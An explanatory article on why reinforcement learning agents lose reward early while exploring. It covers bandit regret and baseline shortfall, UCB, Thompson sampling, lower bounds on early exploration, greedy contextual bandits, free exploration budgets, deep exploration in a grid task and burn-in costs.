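# Why reinforcement learning agents lose value early, and how the cost of exploration is limited

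## What exploration costs and how the cost is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect higher scores later. Engineers use the method to train robots and game players, and to choose which headline, advertisement or price a website shows. No teacher supplies the right answer, so the agent can find out what an action is worth only by taking it. Many actions turn out to be worth less than what the agent, or the system it replaces, could already do. The reward lost on them is the cost of exploration, and most of it tends to fall early in learning. ("Loss" here always means lost reward. It does not mean the error function that programmers minimise when they train a neural network.)

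### Basic terms

Everything outside the agent is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state, which is the situation it is in, and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as a mapping from states to actions. Some tasks, such as a game of chess, have a natural end, and one run of such a task from start to finish is an episode. The number of steps in an episode is its horizon.

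A reward scores a single step, but the agent should aim for high value, which is the total reward it can expect from a given state onwards if it follows a given policy. A step with a low reward can still lead to high value, just as a chess move that gives up a piece may still win the game. *Learning to Play* (2026) treats value and policy as the two central, linked elements of the subject. The agent never observes a value directly, so it keeps an estimate and revises it as rewards come in. Early on, that estimate is based on very little experience.

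A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that contains the true value with some stated probability. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.40 and 0 otherwise. After 10 trials, a 95% interval for its average reward extends about 0.30 to either side of the estimate. After 100 trials, it extends about 0.10. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many trials, which is one reason an agent loses so much reward while gathering information.

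The bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", is the simplest setting for studying that cost. An agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know. In the standard version, which Slivkins (2019) sets out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, the number of options is fixed, and so is the number of rounds, called the horizon. Each round, the agent picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that option's fixed distribution. It does not learn what rewards the other options would have given. A news site faces this problem when it picks one headline per visitor and counts clicks, as does, roughly, a doctor who picks one of several treatments for each new patient.

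A bandit problem has no changing state, so a bad choice reduces only that round's reward and leaves the next round's options as they were. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before choosing, such as the visitor's location, and can match the option to it, but its choice still doesn't affect what comes next. In tasks with many linked steps, a bad choice can also reduce later rewards or limit later options.

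### Three ways to explore

A greedy agent always takes the option with the best average so far, so it exploits and never explores. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) points out that the best option may do poorly on its first trial, after which a greedy agent never returns to it. Early success with a worse option can also trap the agent. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulates a greedy agent choosing among three options that pay off 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The agent starts out expecting 50% from each. If the 70% option succeeds on its first two trials, the agent's estimate for it rises above 50%, and further trials pull that estimate towards 70%. The estimates for the other two options stay at 50%, so the agent has no reason to try them.

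Epsilon-greedy is the crudest fix. With a small probability ε, often set near 0.1, the agent picks an option at random; otherwise it takes the one that looks best. This ensures that it keeps testing every option, but it also keeps losing value to random choices after it has learned all it needs. With a constant ε, losses therefore grow in proportion to time, as *Online Learning* (2018) notes, and the usual remedy is to lower ε as the agent gains experience.

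Optimism directs the trials better. The agent computes a confidence interval for each option and takes the option whose upper end is highest, hence the name upper confidence bound, or UCB. In the version that Slivkins describes, the agent tries every option once and from then on picks the largest value of

$$\bar{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n(a)}}$$

where $\bar{\mu}(a)$ is the average reward from option $a$ so far, $n(a)$ the number of times the agent has tried it, and $T$ the horizon. An option can come top because it pays well or because the agent has hardly tried it. Each further trial shrinks the added term, so an option that came top through ignorance alone soon drops back.

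Thompson sampling replaces the upper bound with a random draw. It dates from 1933, in what *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) identifies as the first paper on the bandit problem. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's average reward. Each round it draws one value from each distribution, takes the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution with the result. In an example from Russo and colleagues, the agent has tried two options 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third option 5 times, with 2 successes. Thompson sampling then picks the first option about 82% of the time, the second practically never, and the third about 18% of the time. These percentages equal the probability, given the evidence, that each option is the best. Epsilon-greedy would spend as many random trials on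 the second option as on the third, even though the second has almost no chance of being the best.

### Regret and baseline shortfall

Researchers usually measure what exploration costs by regret: the total reward the best policy would have earned, minus what the agent earned. For a bandit, write $\mu(a)$ for the average pay of option $a$, $\mu^*$ for that of the best option, and $a_t$ for the option the agent picks in round $t$. Slivkins defines regret after $T$ rounds as

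$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Each round adds to regret the gap between the average reward of the best option and that of the chosen one. This gap is never negative, so total regret can level off but cannot fall. A lucky run of rewards can briefly beat the average, but regret is calculated from average rewards and so leaves out this luck. A good algorithm can slow the growth of regret, which happens in recognisable phases.

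Regret has a practical drawback: nobody can compute it in a live system, because nobody knows what the best policy would have earned. Whoever puts a learning agent to work generally has a more modest question. There is already a trusted way of doing the job, the baseline policy, and the question is whether the agent earns more or less than that would have. Baseline shortfall answers it. With $\mu_0$ for the baseline's average pay per round,

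$$B(T) = \mu_0 T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

The formulas differ in one symbol. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, at one point words regret loosely enough to cover both, as a comparison with "a reference policy". But the two quantities behave differently over time, and subtracting one from the other shows why:

$$B(T) = R(T) - (\mu^* - \mu_0)\,T$$

The last term is the baseline's regret, the reward it forgoes by never looking for a better policy. It grows at a steady rate for as long as the baseline is used. The agent's regret usually grows fast at first and slowly afterwards. So the shortfall rises while the agent gives up reward to gather information, peaks when the agent's reward per round catches up with the baseline's, and then falls. Once the shortfall drops below zero, the agent has collected more total reward than the baseline, even counting its early losses. If the baseline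 is already the best policy available, the last term is zero, the two measures are equal, and the agent can never recover the reward it lost by exploring.

Three numbers describe an early loss. Its depth is how far the agent's reward per round falls below the baseline's. Its total cost is the largest cumulative shortfall the agent reaches. Its break-even point is when that shortfall returns to zero. These numbers can vary independently. An agent that earns 0.06 less than the baseline per round for 500 rounds and one that earns 0.30 less for 100 rounds both fall 30 behind, but an operator might tolerate the first and shut down the second because its loss is deeper.

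### A worked example with six options

Suppose an agent has one known option and five it has never tried. The known option gives an average reward of 0.50 per round and serves as the baseline. One of the untried options gives 0.60 and the other four give 0.40, but the agent has no data showing which is which.

Suppose the agent tries each of the five options 100 times, in rotation, and then settles on the one with the best average. Slivkins calls this method Explore-First and describes its performance during the trial phase as "just terrible". The 500 trials earn 220, with 60 from the good option and 40 from each of the poor ones. The known option would have earned 250, so the agent is 30 behind, a loss of 0.06 per round, or 12% of what the known option would have earned. After the trials, the agent earns 0.10 more per round than the known option would, so it breaks even 300 rounds later,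 at round 800.

| Round | Agent's total | Known option's total | Best option's total | Regret | Baseline shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 50 | 60 | 16 | 6 |
| 500 | 220 | 250 | 300 | 80 | 30 |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | 480 | 80 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 520 | 500 | 600 | 80 | −20 |
| 2,000 | 1,120 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 80 | −120 |

Regret reaches 80 when the trials end and stays there. The shortfall shrinks from 30 to zero and then becomes a gain, which reaches 120. Whether the trials were worth it depends on how long the agent stays in use. If the operator retires it at round 700, it finishes 10 behind. The order of the trials also affects how large the shortfall gets. If the agent had finished trying each option before starting the next, and the 0.60 option had happened to come last, the shortfall would have peaked at 40 in round 400.

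Reducing the trials to ten per option shortens exploration to 50 rounds and puts the agent just 3 behind, but ten trials are too few to tell an average reward of 0.60 from one of 0.40 reliably. If each trial gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the agent breaks ties at random, it picks one of the four poor options as the best about 42% of the time. With 100 trials per option, this happens less than 1% of the time.

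A more careful agent would leave the known option only for a challenger whose trial average exceeds 0.50. With ten trials each, it moves to the right option 51% of the time, moves to a wrong one 31% of the time, and stays with the known option 18% of the time. An agent that chose correctly breaks even at round 80 and is 72 ahead by round 800. One that chose wrongly and never reconsiders is 78 behind by round 800, and the trials account for only 3 of that.

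The short trial still earns more on average than the long trial until somewhere between rounds 900 and 1,000, because it spends much less time on poor options. Over a longer horizon the long trial earns more, and its result is far more predictable over any number of rounds.

### Three causes of early loss

The loss of 30 and the loss of 78 have different causes. The agent lost the 30 by deliberately trying options it had no reason to prefer, so that it could learn about them. A designer can estimate this kind of loss in advance and limit it by limiting the number of trials. But the loss can continue after learning is complete. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε fixed at 0.1 would keep choosing at random among all six options in one round out of ten. A random choice yields 0.45 on average, 0.15 less than the best option, so the agent would lose another 15 every 1,000 rounds for as long as it runs.

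Wrong estimates account for 75 of the 78. These losses occur when the agent is exploiting, not exploring, and its estimates favour the wrong option. Some of the error is chance, because the agent has few observations, but some is systematic and is called maximisation bias. An agent that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance. In the ten-trial example, the option with the highest estimate averages about 0.66 in its trials, which is more than the true average reward of any option. Its own true average reward, taken over right and wrong picks, is about 0.52.

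The same bias affects agents that learn values over several steps. Murphy discusses a small task in which an agent first turns left or right. Turning right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Turning left also gives 0 but leads to a state with many possible actions, whose rewards average −0.1 and vary widely. Left is the worse choice, but an agent that uses Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action, may prefer it for a time because a few of the many actions have given high rewards by chance. One remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two separate sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value, so that a chance high reward that gets an action chosen does not also inflate its estimated value.

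An agent that overrates an option will take it and, if it keeps updating its estimate, will correct the error when the rewards are lower than expected. But if it underrates an option, it avoids that option and so collects no evidence that would correct the estimate. A greedy agent can therefore keep choosing a worse option, and some continued exploration can reduce losses in the long run.

Instability of the learning algorithm is a different kind of fault. Many agents use bootstrapping, which means they update the value estimate of a state from the reward just received plus their own estimate for the next state. They also often learn from data that another policy produced, and store their estimates in a neural network or another compact formula, where changing the estimate for one state shifts the estimates for others. Each technique is useful alone, but Murphy explains that the three together,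 which researchers call the deadly triad, can create a loop in which errors in the estimates cause further errors.

Baird's counterexample, the classic demonstration, has seven states and two actions. Every reward is zero, so the true value of every state is also zero. The agent estimates these values with a formula that has eight adjustable numbers and could represent them exactly. The agent is trying to evaluate a policy that always takes one action, but its data come from a policy that takes the other action six times out of seven. Under the ordinary update rule, the adjustable numbers grow without limit.

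Exploration did not cause this problem, so neither more data nor fewer or better-chosen trials would fix it. The remedies change the learning rule. A common one is to compute the updates from a frozen copy of the network that is refreshed only occasionally, so that the target doesn't shift every time the estimates change. Unlike a bandit agent that only keeps an average for each option, an agent built on a neural network faces this danger, and may face it even after extensive training, when live learning begins.

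## Why losses grow fastest at the start

An agent with little data cannot tell good options from bad ones. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018) finds that regret in bandit problems grows in three phases as a result. At first it grows almost in a straight line, because the agent divides its trials almost evenly among the options. In the second phase, differences begin to show and the agent shifts towards the better options. In the last phase, the agent has almost certainly found the best option and only rechecks the others now and then, so regret grows very slowly, with the logarithm of time.

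Researchers had long assumed that the straight-line phase existed, but earlier proofs covered only certain kinds of bandit problem. The 2018 proof covers every kind, under mild conditions on the agent.

During the first phase, the agent earns roughly the average of all its options. An already trusted baseline policy usually earns more, so the baseline shortfall also tends to grow fastest in this phase.

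### How hard two options are to tell apart

The length of the first phase depends on how much evidence one trial gives. Suppose an option succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent wants to rule out that the true rate is $q$. Some results are likelier under $p$ and others under $q$, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly a result favours $p$. The average of that logarithm, when $p$ is the truth, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

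$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\,\big(\ln p - \ln q\big) + (1-p)\,\big(\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\big)$$

It is zero when the two rates are equal and rises as they move apart. Evidence from separate trials adds up, so $n$ trials give $n$ times as much as one.

The rates of 0.40 and 0.60 in the earlier six-option example have a divergence of 0.081. For 0.04 and 0.05 it is 0.0011, so an agent needs about 72 times as many trials to gather the same evidence. Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of trials. The divergence also depends on the rates themselves. Rates of 0.49 and 0.50 are also 0.01 apart, but their divergence is only 0.0002, because results vary more when success and failure are about equally likely.

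For each option that is not the best, $D$ is the smallest divergence between the option's actual rewards and any possible rewards that would put it ahead of the current best. When every trial either succeeds or fails, $D$ is the divergence between the option's success rate and the highest success rate.

### A minimum number of early trials

Theorem 2 in the paper, the central result for the first phase, has one condition. In every problem and over any number of rounds, the strategy must try the best option at least as often, on average, as uniform random choice would. This excludes strategies such as "always take option 1", which has no regret when option 1 is the best. Garivier and colleagues note that all the well-performing strategies they could think of, including UCB and Thompson sampling, meet the condition.

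Let $K$ be the number of options, and let $N$ be the number of times, on average, that the agent takes a given option in the first $T$ rounds. Then

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{T}{K}\left(1 - \sqrt{2TD}\right)$$

An equal split would give the option $T/K$ trials, and the bracket limits how far below that number the agent can go. The bracket is at least one half up to round $1/(8D)$, so until then even a bad option receives at least half an equal share.

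The proof compares the real world with a second world that is identical except that the option in question gives slightly more reward than the best of the others. Since that option is the best in the second world, the condition requires that it receive at least $T/K$ trials there. An agent in the real world would do better to try it less often, but can do so only if it can tell from its data which world it is in. Only trials of this option help it tell, since the other options give the same rewards in both worlds. Each such trial gives evidence $D$ on average, so $N$ trials give $ND$.

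The agent chooses its actions by processing its data, and processing cannot add evidence. The share of trials that the option receives can therefore differ between the two worlds only as far as the evidence allows. With $N'$ for the average number of trials in the second world,

$$N D \;\ge\; \mathrm{kl}\!\left(\frac{N}{T}, \frac{N'}{T}\right)$$

The rest is algebra. If $N$ is at least $T/K$, there is nothing to prove. If it is smaller, the left side is at most $TD/K$. On the right, $N'/T$ is at least $1/K$, and a standard inequality then makes the divergence at least $\frac{K}{2}\left(\frac{1}{K}-\frac{N}{T}\right)^2$. Putting the two together gives

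$$\left(\frac{1}{K}-\frac{N}{T}\right)^2 \le \frac{2TD}{K^2}$$

and taking square roots gives the theorem. The argument never mentions how the agent chooses, so a cleverer exploration rule cannot get round it.

### Six options with low success rates

Garivier and colleagues use an example with six options that succeed 5%, 4%, 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5% of the time. With six options, half an even share is a twelfth of the trials. The theorem guarantees each of the five worse options at least that much for the following number of rounds:

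| Success rate | Divergence from being the best | Rounds with at least a twelfth of the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0011 | 110 |
| 0.02 | 0.0121 | 10 |
| 0.015 | 0.0176 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0247 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 0.0345 | 3 |

By round 110, the 0.04 option has had at least nine trials on average. The agent cannot rule it out sooner because successes are too rare to distinguish it reliably from the best option. If the agent splits 110 rounds evenly, each option gets about 18 trials, in which the best option succeeds 0.9 times on average and the 0.04 option 0.7 times. In many runs, neither succeeds.

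These figures are minimums, and the real first phase is longer. In a separate test with two options that succeed 50% and 49% of the time, the guarantee covers the first 625 rounds. Over 1,000 simulated runs, Thompson sampling chose the worse option in between a quarter and a half of those rounds, as the theorem predicts, but the near-even split seemed to continue after them.

The researchers averaged 500 runs of Thompson sampling on the six options. Regret rose in nearly a straight line at first, with no sign of a logarithmic curve. An agent that splits its trials evenly among these options earns 0.023 per round, less than half the 0.05 that the best option earns. If the 0.04 option were the baseline, this agent would fall behind by 0.017 per round, or 42% of the baseline's reward.

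### Why the classic bound misleads over short horizons

The theory of the last phase dates to 1985, when Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on regret that researchers still use as the standard for a good bandit algorithm. The bound applies to any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$ on every problem in the class considered. In the long run, such an algorithm must try each worse option at least about $\ln T / D$ times.

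A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. After $n$ trials of an option, the chance that a better option would have produced equally poor results is around $e^{-nD}$. Wrongly dismissing the best option could cost the agent reward in every remaining round, up to $T$ of them, so the agent should bring that chance down to about $1/T$. This takes $n = \ln T/D$ trials. Multiplying by the reward lost on each trial, and adding up over the worse options, gives the Lai-Robbins bound:

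$$R(T) \;\gtrsim\; \ln T \sum_{a} \frac{\mu^* - \mu(a)}{D_a}$$

Garivier and colleagues derive this from the same comparison of two worlds. In their six-option example, the sum is about 16.3, so every tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 37 to the bound. If an agent kept splitting its trials evenly, its regret would grow tenfold instead.

The bound applies in the limit as $T$ grows without end, and its formula gives impossible numbers over short horizons. At round 1,000 it gives a regret of 112 for the six options, but an agent that took the worst option every time would have lost only 45 by then, and one that split its choices evenly would have lost 27. The formula stays above the always-worst agent's regret until about round 2,900, and above the even split's until about round 5,200. It also has the wrong shape over short horizons, since a logarithmic curve starts to flatten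 at once, while actual regret keeps climbing at a steady rate.

The error shrinks slowly as $T$ grows. Garivier and colleagues prove a version of the bound for large $T$ with a correction of order $\ln(\ln T)$ that reduces the required number of trials. Without any constant multiplier, the correction is 23% of the main term at 20,000 rounds and 19% at a million. In the six-option simulation, the regret of Thompson sampling would reach the supposed lower bound only after an extremely large number of rounds.

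Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, found the same with real ratings. The options were the ten most-rated films in a public collection, and a trial succeeded if a randomly drawn viewer had given the film at least four stars out of five. After 20,000 rounds, three algorithms that match the Lai-Robbins bound in the limit had incurred 53% to 81% of the regret given by the formula. Balsubramani broke this gap down by the steps of the proof and concluded that the long-run requirement overstates what an agent needs over practical horizons. UCB1, a common upper-confidence-bound method, did much worse than the other three, incurring about four times the formula's regret.

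### More options, longer first phase

An agent makes one trial per round however many options it has, so with twice as many options, evidence about each one builds up half as fast. Theorem 2 captures only part of this effect, because the period $1/(8D)$ does not depend on $K$. Two other theorems in the same paper capture more of it but require extra conditions.

One result compares a single worse option with the best. It applies only to agents that treat two equally good best options alike, whatever their labels. Up to round $K/(32D)$, the worse option receives either at least an even share of the trials or, on average, at least half as many as the best option. For the 0.04 option among six, this period lasts 166 rounds. With 60 options, it would last about 1,660.

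The other theorem counts all the worse options jointly and also requires the agent to take the best option at least as often when the others get worse. Here $D$ is the divergence between the worst option and the best. If there is a single best option, the worse options together receive at least $\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$ of the trials up to round $K/(8D)$. Garivier and colleagues apply the theorem to seven options with success rates between 0.043 and 0.05. For the worst of these, Theorem 2 gives a period of 231 rounds. The joint theorem gives 1,619 rounds, seven times as long.

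Suppose a news site tests 60 headlines, of which one attracts 5% of visitors and the rest 4%. By the joint theorem, about half of the first 6,600 visitors or more will see one of the weaker headlines. With six headlines the corresponding period is about 660 visitors. Cutting a list of candidates before the test starts is therefore one of the simplest ways to limit early losses, provided the cut does not remove the best one. (In tasks with many steps, where the agent has to compare actions in many different states, a related delay is the burn-in cost, the experience an algorithm needs before its best regret guarantee applies.)

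### Prior knowledge

The theorems apply to an agent that starts with no justified preference among its options, but outside knowledge can give it one. The proof of Theorem 2 requires a second possible world where the option is the best. If engineers know that one option cannot succeed more than 3% of the time and that another succeeds 5% of the time, no such world exists for the first option. Its $D$ is then infinite, the minimum no longer applies, and the agent can skip the option.

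An agent also benefits from knowing how good the best option is, even if it doesn't know which option that is. Garivier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this knowledge can keep total regret below a fixed ceiling, however long the agent runs. The agent can rule out any option that falls short of the known value, and once it finds one that keeps reaching that value, it no longer needs to compare that option with the rest.

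An agent that starts with a confident but wrong estimate can lose more than one that starts with no estimate. Suppose an agent believes that an option succeeds 10% of the time, as firmly as if it had seen 20 successes in 200 trials, when the true rate is 1%. It needs about 250 real trials before its estimate falls to 5%, and over those trials it gets about ten fewer successes than it would from an option that succeeds 5% of the time. An estimate that is too low can last longer, because the agent seldom tries an option it underrates.

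### Varied contexts

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information about each case before it chooses, and differences between cases can provide some of the exploration. Suppose one drug works better for some patients and a second drug works better for others. An agent that always prescribes the drug that looks better for the current patient will still use both, because its patients differ. It therefore gathers evidence on each drug without giving any patient the one it believes is worse.

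Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved when this is enough. In their model a list of numbers $X$ describes each case, and the reward of each option is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The agent estimates the weights for each option by ordinary regression and takes the option with the higher prediction. The main condition, covariate diversity, is that for every direction $u$,

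$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top \,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \;\ge\; \lambda_0 > 0$$

The condition requires that, for any line through the origin, the cases on each side still vary in every respect that matters. With two options, the agent's current estimates define such a line, and the agent chooses a different option on each side. So however wrong the estimates are, both options keep receiving cases varied enough to correct every weight. Under this condition and some standard ones, the regret of purely greedy choice grows only logarithmically, the slowest rate any algorithm can achieve in this setting. The agent still makes mistakes early on because its first estimates are poor, but none of its losses come from deliberate exploration.

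The condition fails in some ordinary situations. If a reward includes a part that is the same for every case, one option may look better for everybody, and the algorithm then collects no more data on the other. With three or more options, a greedy algorithm can also drop a good one early. Bastani and colleagues therefore designed Greedy-First, which starts out greedy, monitors whether the data on every option remain varied enough, and switches to an algorithm that explores if they do not.

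One study simulated 1,000 problems with two options over 10,000 rounds. When contexts were diverse, greedy choice had the lowest regret, even against a version of Thompson sampling that started with correct prior knowledge. When the rewards included a constant part, greedy choice got stuck in some problems, and its average regret grew in proportion to time. Greedy-First did best there, although it switched to exploring in only 69 of the 1,000 problems (139 when the other algorithms had incorrect prior knowledge).

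Results on four sets of health data were mixed. Greedy choice and Greedy-First did best on two of them, recordings of brain activity and of eye movements. On a third, of fetal heart monitoring, greedy choice got stuck and exploration was necessary in nearly every run. The fourth concerned doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Greedy choice had the lowest regret, but it gave no patient the high dose, which was right for only a few. The score counted every wrong dose equally. If errors for high-dose patients had counted for more, as they might in a clinic, greedy choice would have done badly. An agent can therefore have a low average loss even if it never learns the right action for a small group.

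### Trials before losses count

Many systems go through a period when mistakes do little harm, such as when a robot is still in a laboratory or only a few test users see a website feature. *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hou, Zhong and Tan, 2026) studies how best to use such a period. The agent gets a limited number of initial trials, and regret counts only after they run out.

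Over all rounds, free or not, the agent must still try each worse option about $\ln T/D$ times in the long run, so a free trial reduces regret only by replacing one that counts toward regret. The interesting budgets of free trials are therefore those that grow in proportion to $\ln T$. A fixed budget doesn't change the long-run rate of regret, because the number of trials needed keeps growing. If the budget grows faster than $\ln T$, the problem becomes easy, because the agent can use a standard method that repeatedly discards the worse half of the options, keep the winner, and lose almost nothing afterwards.

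Between these extremes, Hou and colleagues show that an agent should keep using free trials on a bad option even after recognising it as bad, whereas an agent searching for the best option would stop. Otherwise, the algorithm that takes over will go back to the bad option and incur regret on the remaining checks. The worst options deserve the most attention because each later trial of them adds the most regret. In the six-option example above, the four worst options account for only 19% of the trials in the long-run formula but 45% of the regret.

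The agent does not know at first which options are bad, so the proposed method starts by trying them all equally often. When one option is clearly performing worse than the others, the method estimates $\ln T/D$ for it and continues until that option has had that many trials, plus a safety margin. Once the free budget runs out, the method switches to an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which keeps all the data collected so far.

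In a simple case with two groups of options, one good and one slightly worse, how much regret the agent avoids depends on its budget of free trials. With a very small budget, the agent cannot reliably tell the groups apart, and it spends many of its free trials on good options, which would have added no regret anyway. With a medium budget, it has identified the worse group, and nearly every additional free trial replaces one that would have added regret. With a large budget, almost all of the regret that grows with $\ln T$ disappears.

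In simulations with ten options and horizons from 40,000 to 1.28 million rounds, the free budget was 80% of the trials the long-run formula requires. Using an ordinary algorithm in the free period reduced regret somewhat, trying all options equally reduced it more, and the new method reduced it most. Equal trials worked well when nine options were equally bad. When four were close to the best and five were far worse, equal trials did little better than the ordinary algorithm, and the new method had a larger advantage.

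This assumes that the options give the same rewards after launch as they did in the free period. If the rewards change, the early data become less useful, and if they change enough, the data don't help at all. A robot that has tested its controllers on a dry laboratory floor may have to test them again on a wet one after launch, when poor results count as losses.

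## Why tasks with many steps take longer to learn

An agent in a bandit problem can try any option in any round, but in a task with many steps it can try an action only in a state it has reached. Reaching some states takes a long series of correct moves, and a mistake along the way can keep the agent from learning about the states that come after it.

### A chain of 20 choices

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) isolates this difficulty in an $N \times N$ grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has two actions. Both move it down one row, but one moves it a column left and the other a column right, so every episode lasts $N$ steps. Which action moves it right varies from square to square, and the agent can find out only by trying one. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure with a reward of 1 or a bomb with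 a reward of $-1$, with equal probability. Each move right along the diagonal carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, which adds up to 0.01 for the whole trip, and moves left carry no penalty.

With 20 rows, the agent must move right 20 consecutive times to open the chest. A single move left puts it below the diagonal, and it cannot get back in that episode. An agent that chooses at random therefore opens the chest with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about once in a million episodes. With 50 rows, the random agent would need about $10^{15}$ episodes.

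Epsilon-greedy does even worse than choosing actions at random. The agent soon learns that moving right brings a small penalty and moving left brings none, so left becomes its greedy choice. With ε at 0.1, it then moves right only 5% of the time, and 20 such moves in a row have a probability of about $10^{-26}$. A purely greedy agent doesn't head for the chest, because treasure and bomb are equally likely, so the chest is worth nothing on average and doesn't make up for the small, certain penalty of getting there.

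A bonus for gaining information does not help if it covers only the next move. Once the agent knows what both buttons do in the first square, pressing them again yields no new information, so the agent goes left to avoid the penalty. A compact formula for the values does not help either. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) describes a similar chain in which random exploration needs exponentially many episodes even when the agent has only a few numbers to learn.

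### Deep exploration

To open the chest, the agent has to make moves that bring neither reward nor information but lead to a place where it can learn something. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration. One way to achieve it is optimism, where the agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise. It therefore moves right wherever it has learned the correct button, and guesses on each new square of the diagonal. After a wrong guess it can no longer reach the chest in that episode, but it knows the correct button for next time. The agent gets at least one square further in every episode, and opens the chest after about 11 episodes on average and about 20 at most.

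If the chest holds treasure, the best policy earns 0.99 per episode. Compared with that policy, the optimistic agent loses about 10 in total before it finds the treasure, and the random agent loses about a million. The optimistic agent's baseline shortfall is much smaller. The baseline policy always moves left and earns zero, and each failed trip loses less than 0.01, so the shortfall never exceeds 0.2, and the agent recovers all of it the first time it reaches the treasure. If the chest holds a bomb, the agent loses 1.01 in one episode and avoids the chest from then on.

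Thompson sampling also works here, at about half the speed. Before each episode the agent draws a possible world from its beliefs, and in half of the draws the chest holds treasure, so it needs up to about 40 episodes. It must keep the same draw for the whole episode. If it drew again before every move, it would turn away the first time it drew a bomb, and drawing treasure 20 times in a row is as unlikely as making 20 lucky guesses. Osband and colleagues point out that a method from 1998 had this flaw.

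An agent in a large task cannot keep exact beliefs about every possible world. In the 2017 paper, the agent instead adds random noise to its past data, fits a value estimate to the result, and acts greedily on that estimate for an episode. The noise averages out where the agent has plenty of data, but where it has little, the noise can push the estimate well above the true value, which leads the agent to explore there. Even so, random exploration remained the most widely used approach, mainly because programmers lacked practical alternatives for complex tasks.

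The agent in this example has a large advantage because it knows the map and where the chest is. Without the map, an optimistic agent would have to treat every untried action as a possible way to treasure. It can reach 210 squares with two buttons each, so it has 420 actions to try. Only the buttons and the chest are uncertain, and every action always has the same result, so each episode either includes an untried action or already earns the maximum. The agent therefore needs at most 420 episodes, still far fewer than a million. The task is harder when results depend on chance, because the agent must then repeat each action many times to learn its average result.

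### Burn-in cost

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much an agent may have to lose when chance plays a part. Their tasks have $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. Each step pays between 0 and 1, and the effect of an action can depend on when in the episode the agent takes it. For the hardest task of a given size, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is of the order

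$$\min\left\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\; HK\right\}$$

The second term, $HK$, is the most an agent could lose. The two terms are equal when $K = SAH$, and the square root is smaller only when $K$ is larger than that. For up to about $SAH$ episodes, no algorithm can guarantee better than a loss that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, as in the straight-line phase of a bandit problem.

A comparison with bandits shows where the formula comes from. In the hardest tasks, the agent in effect tests one combination of state, action and moment per episode, and the right combination is worth up to $H$. This amounts to a bandit with $SAH$ options. Worst-case regret in a bandit with $n$ options grows like $\sqrt{nK}$ over $K$ rounds. Substituting $SAH$ for $n$ and multiplying by $H$, to account for the value of the right combination, gives $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

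For a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, the crossover comes at about 8,000 episodes, or 160,000 steps. After that, average regret per episode, as a share of the maximum, falls in proportion to $\sqrt{SAH/K}$, reaching 10% at 800,000 episodes and 1% at 80 million.

For years, researchers could prove that an algorithm achieved this rate only once it had gathered far more experience. That amount is the algorithm's burn-in cost. The first algorithm with the best possible long-run rate was UCBVI, an optimistic method from 2017 whose regret is at most of the order

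$$\sqrt{SAH^3K} + H^3S^2A$$

The added term does not grow with $K$, so it hardly matters in the very long run. In the example, however, it is 320 million. Before episode 16 million, this is more than the agent could lose by failing at every step, so the bound guarantees nothing. The square-root term becomes as large as the added term only after about 32 billion episodes.

| Algorithm | Year | Burn-in cost (episodes) | In the example |
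|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | 2017 | $S^3AH^3$ | $3.2 \times 10^{10}$ |
| UCB-Adv | 2020 | $S^6A^4H^{27}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{49}$ |
| MVP | 2021 | $S^3AH$ | $8 \times 10^{7}$ |
| UCBMQ | 2021 | $SAH^5$ | $1.3 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Modified MVP | 2023 | none | none |

Earlier proofs overstated part of this loss. UCBVI and MVP estimate how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state, and the proofs needed enough data to cover all those probabilities. The agent's estimates also determine where it goes, and so which data it collects next, which makes the errors hard to analyse. Zhang and colleagues handled this dependence and proved that a modified version of MVP has the best possible rate from the first episode. It can still lose heavily at the start, because even at the best possible rate, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first 8,000.

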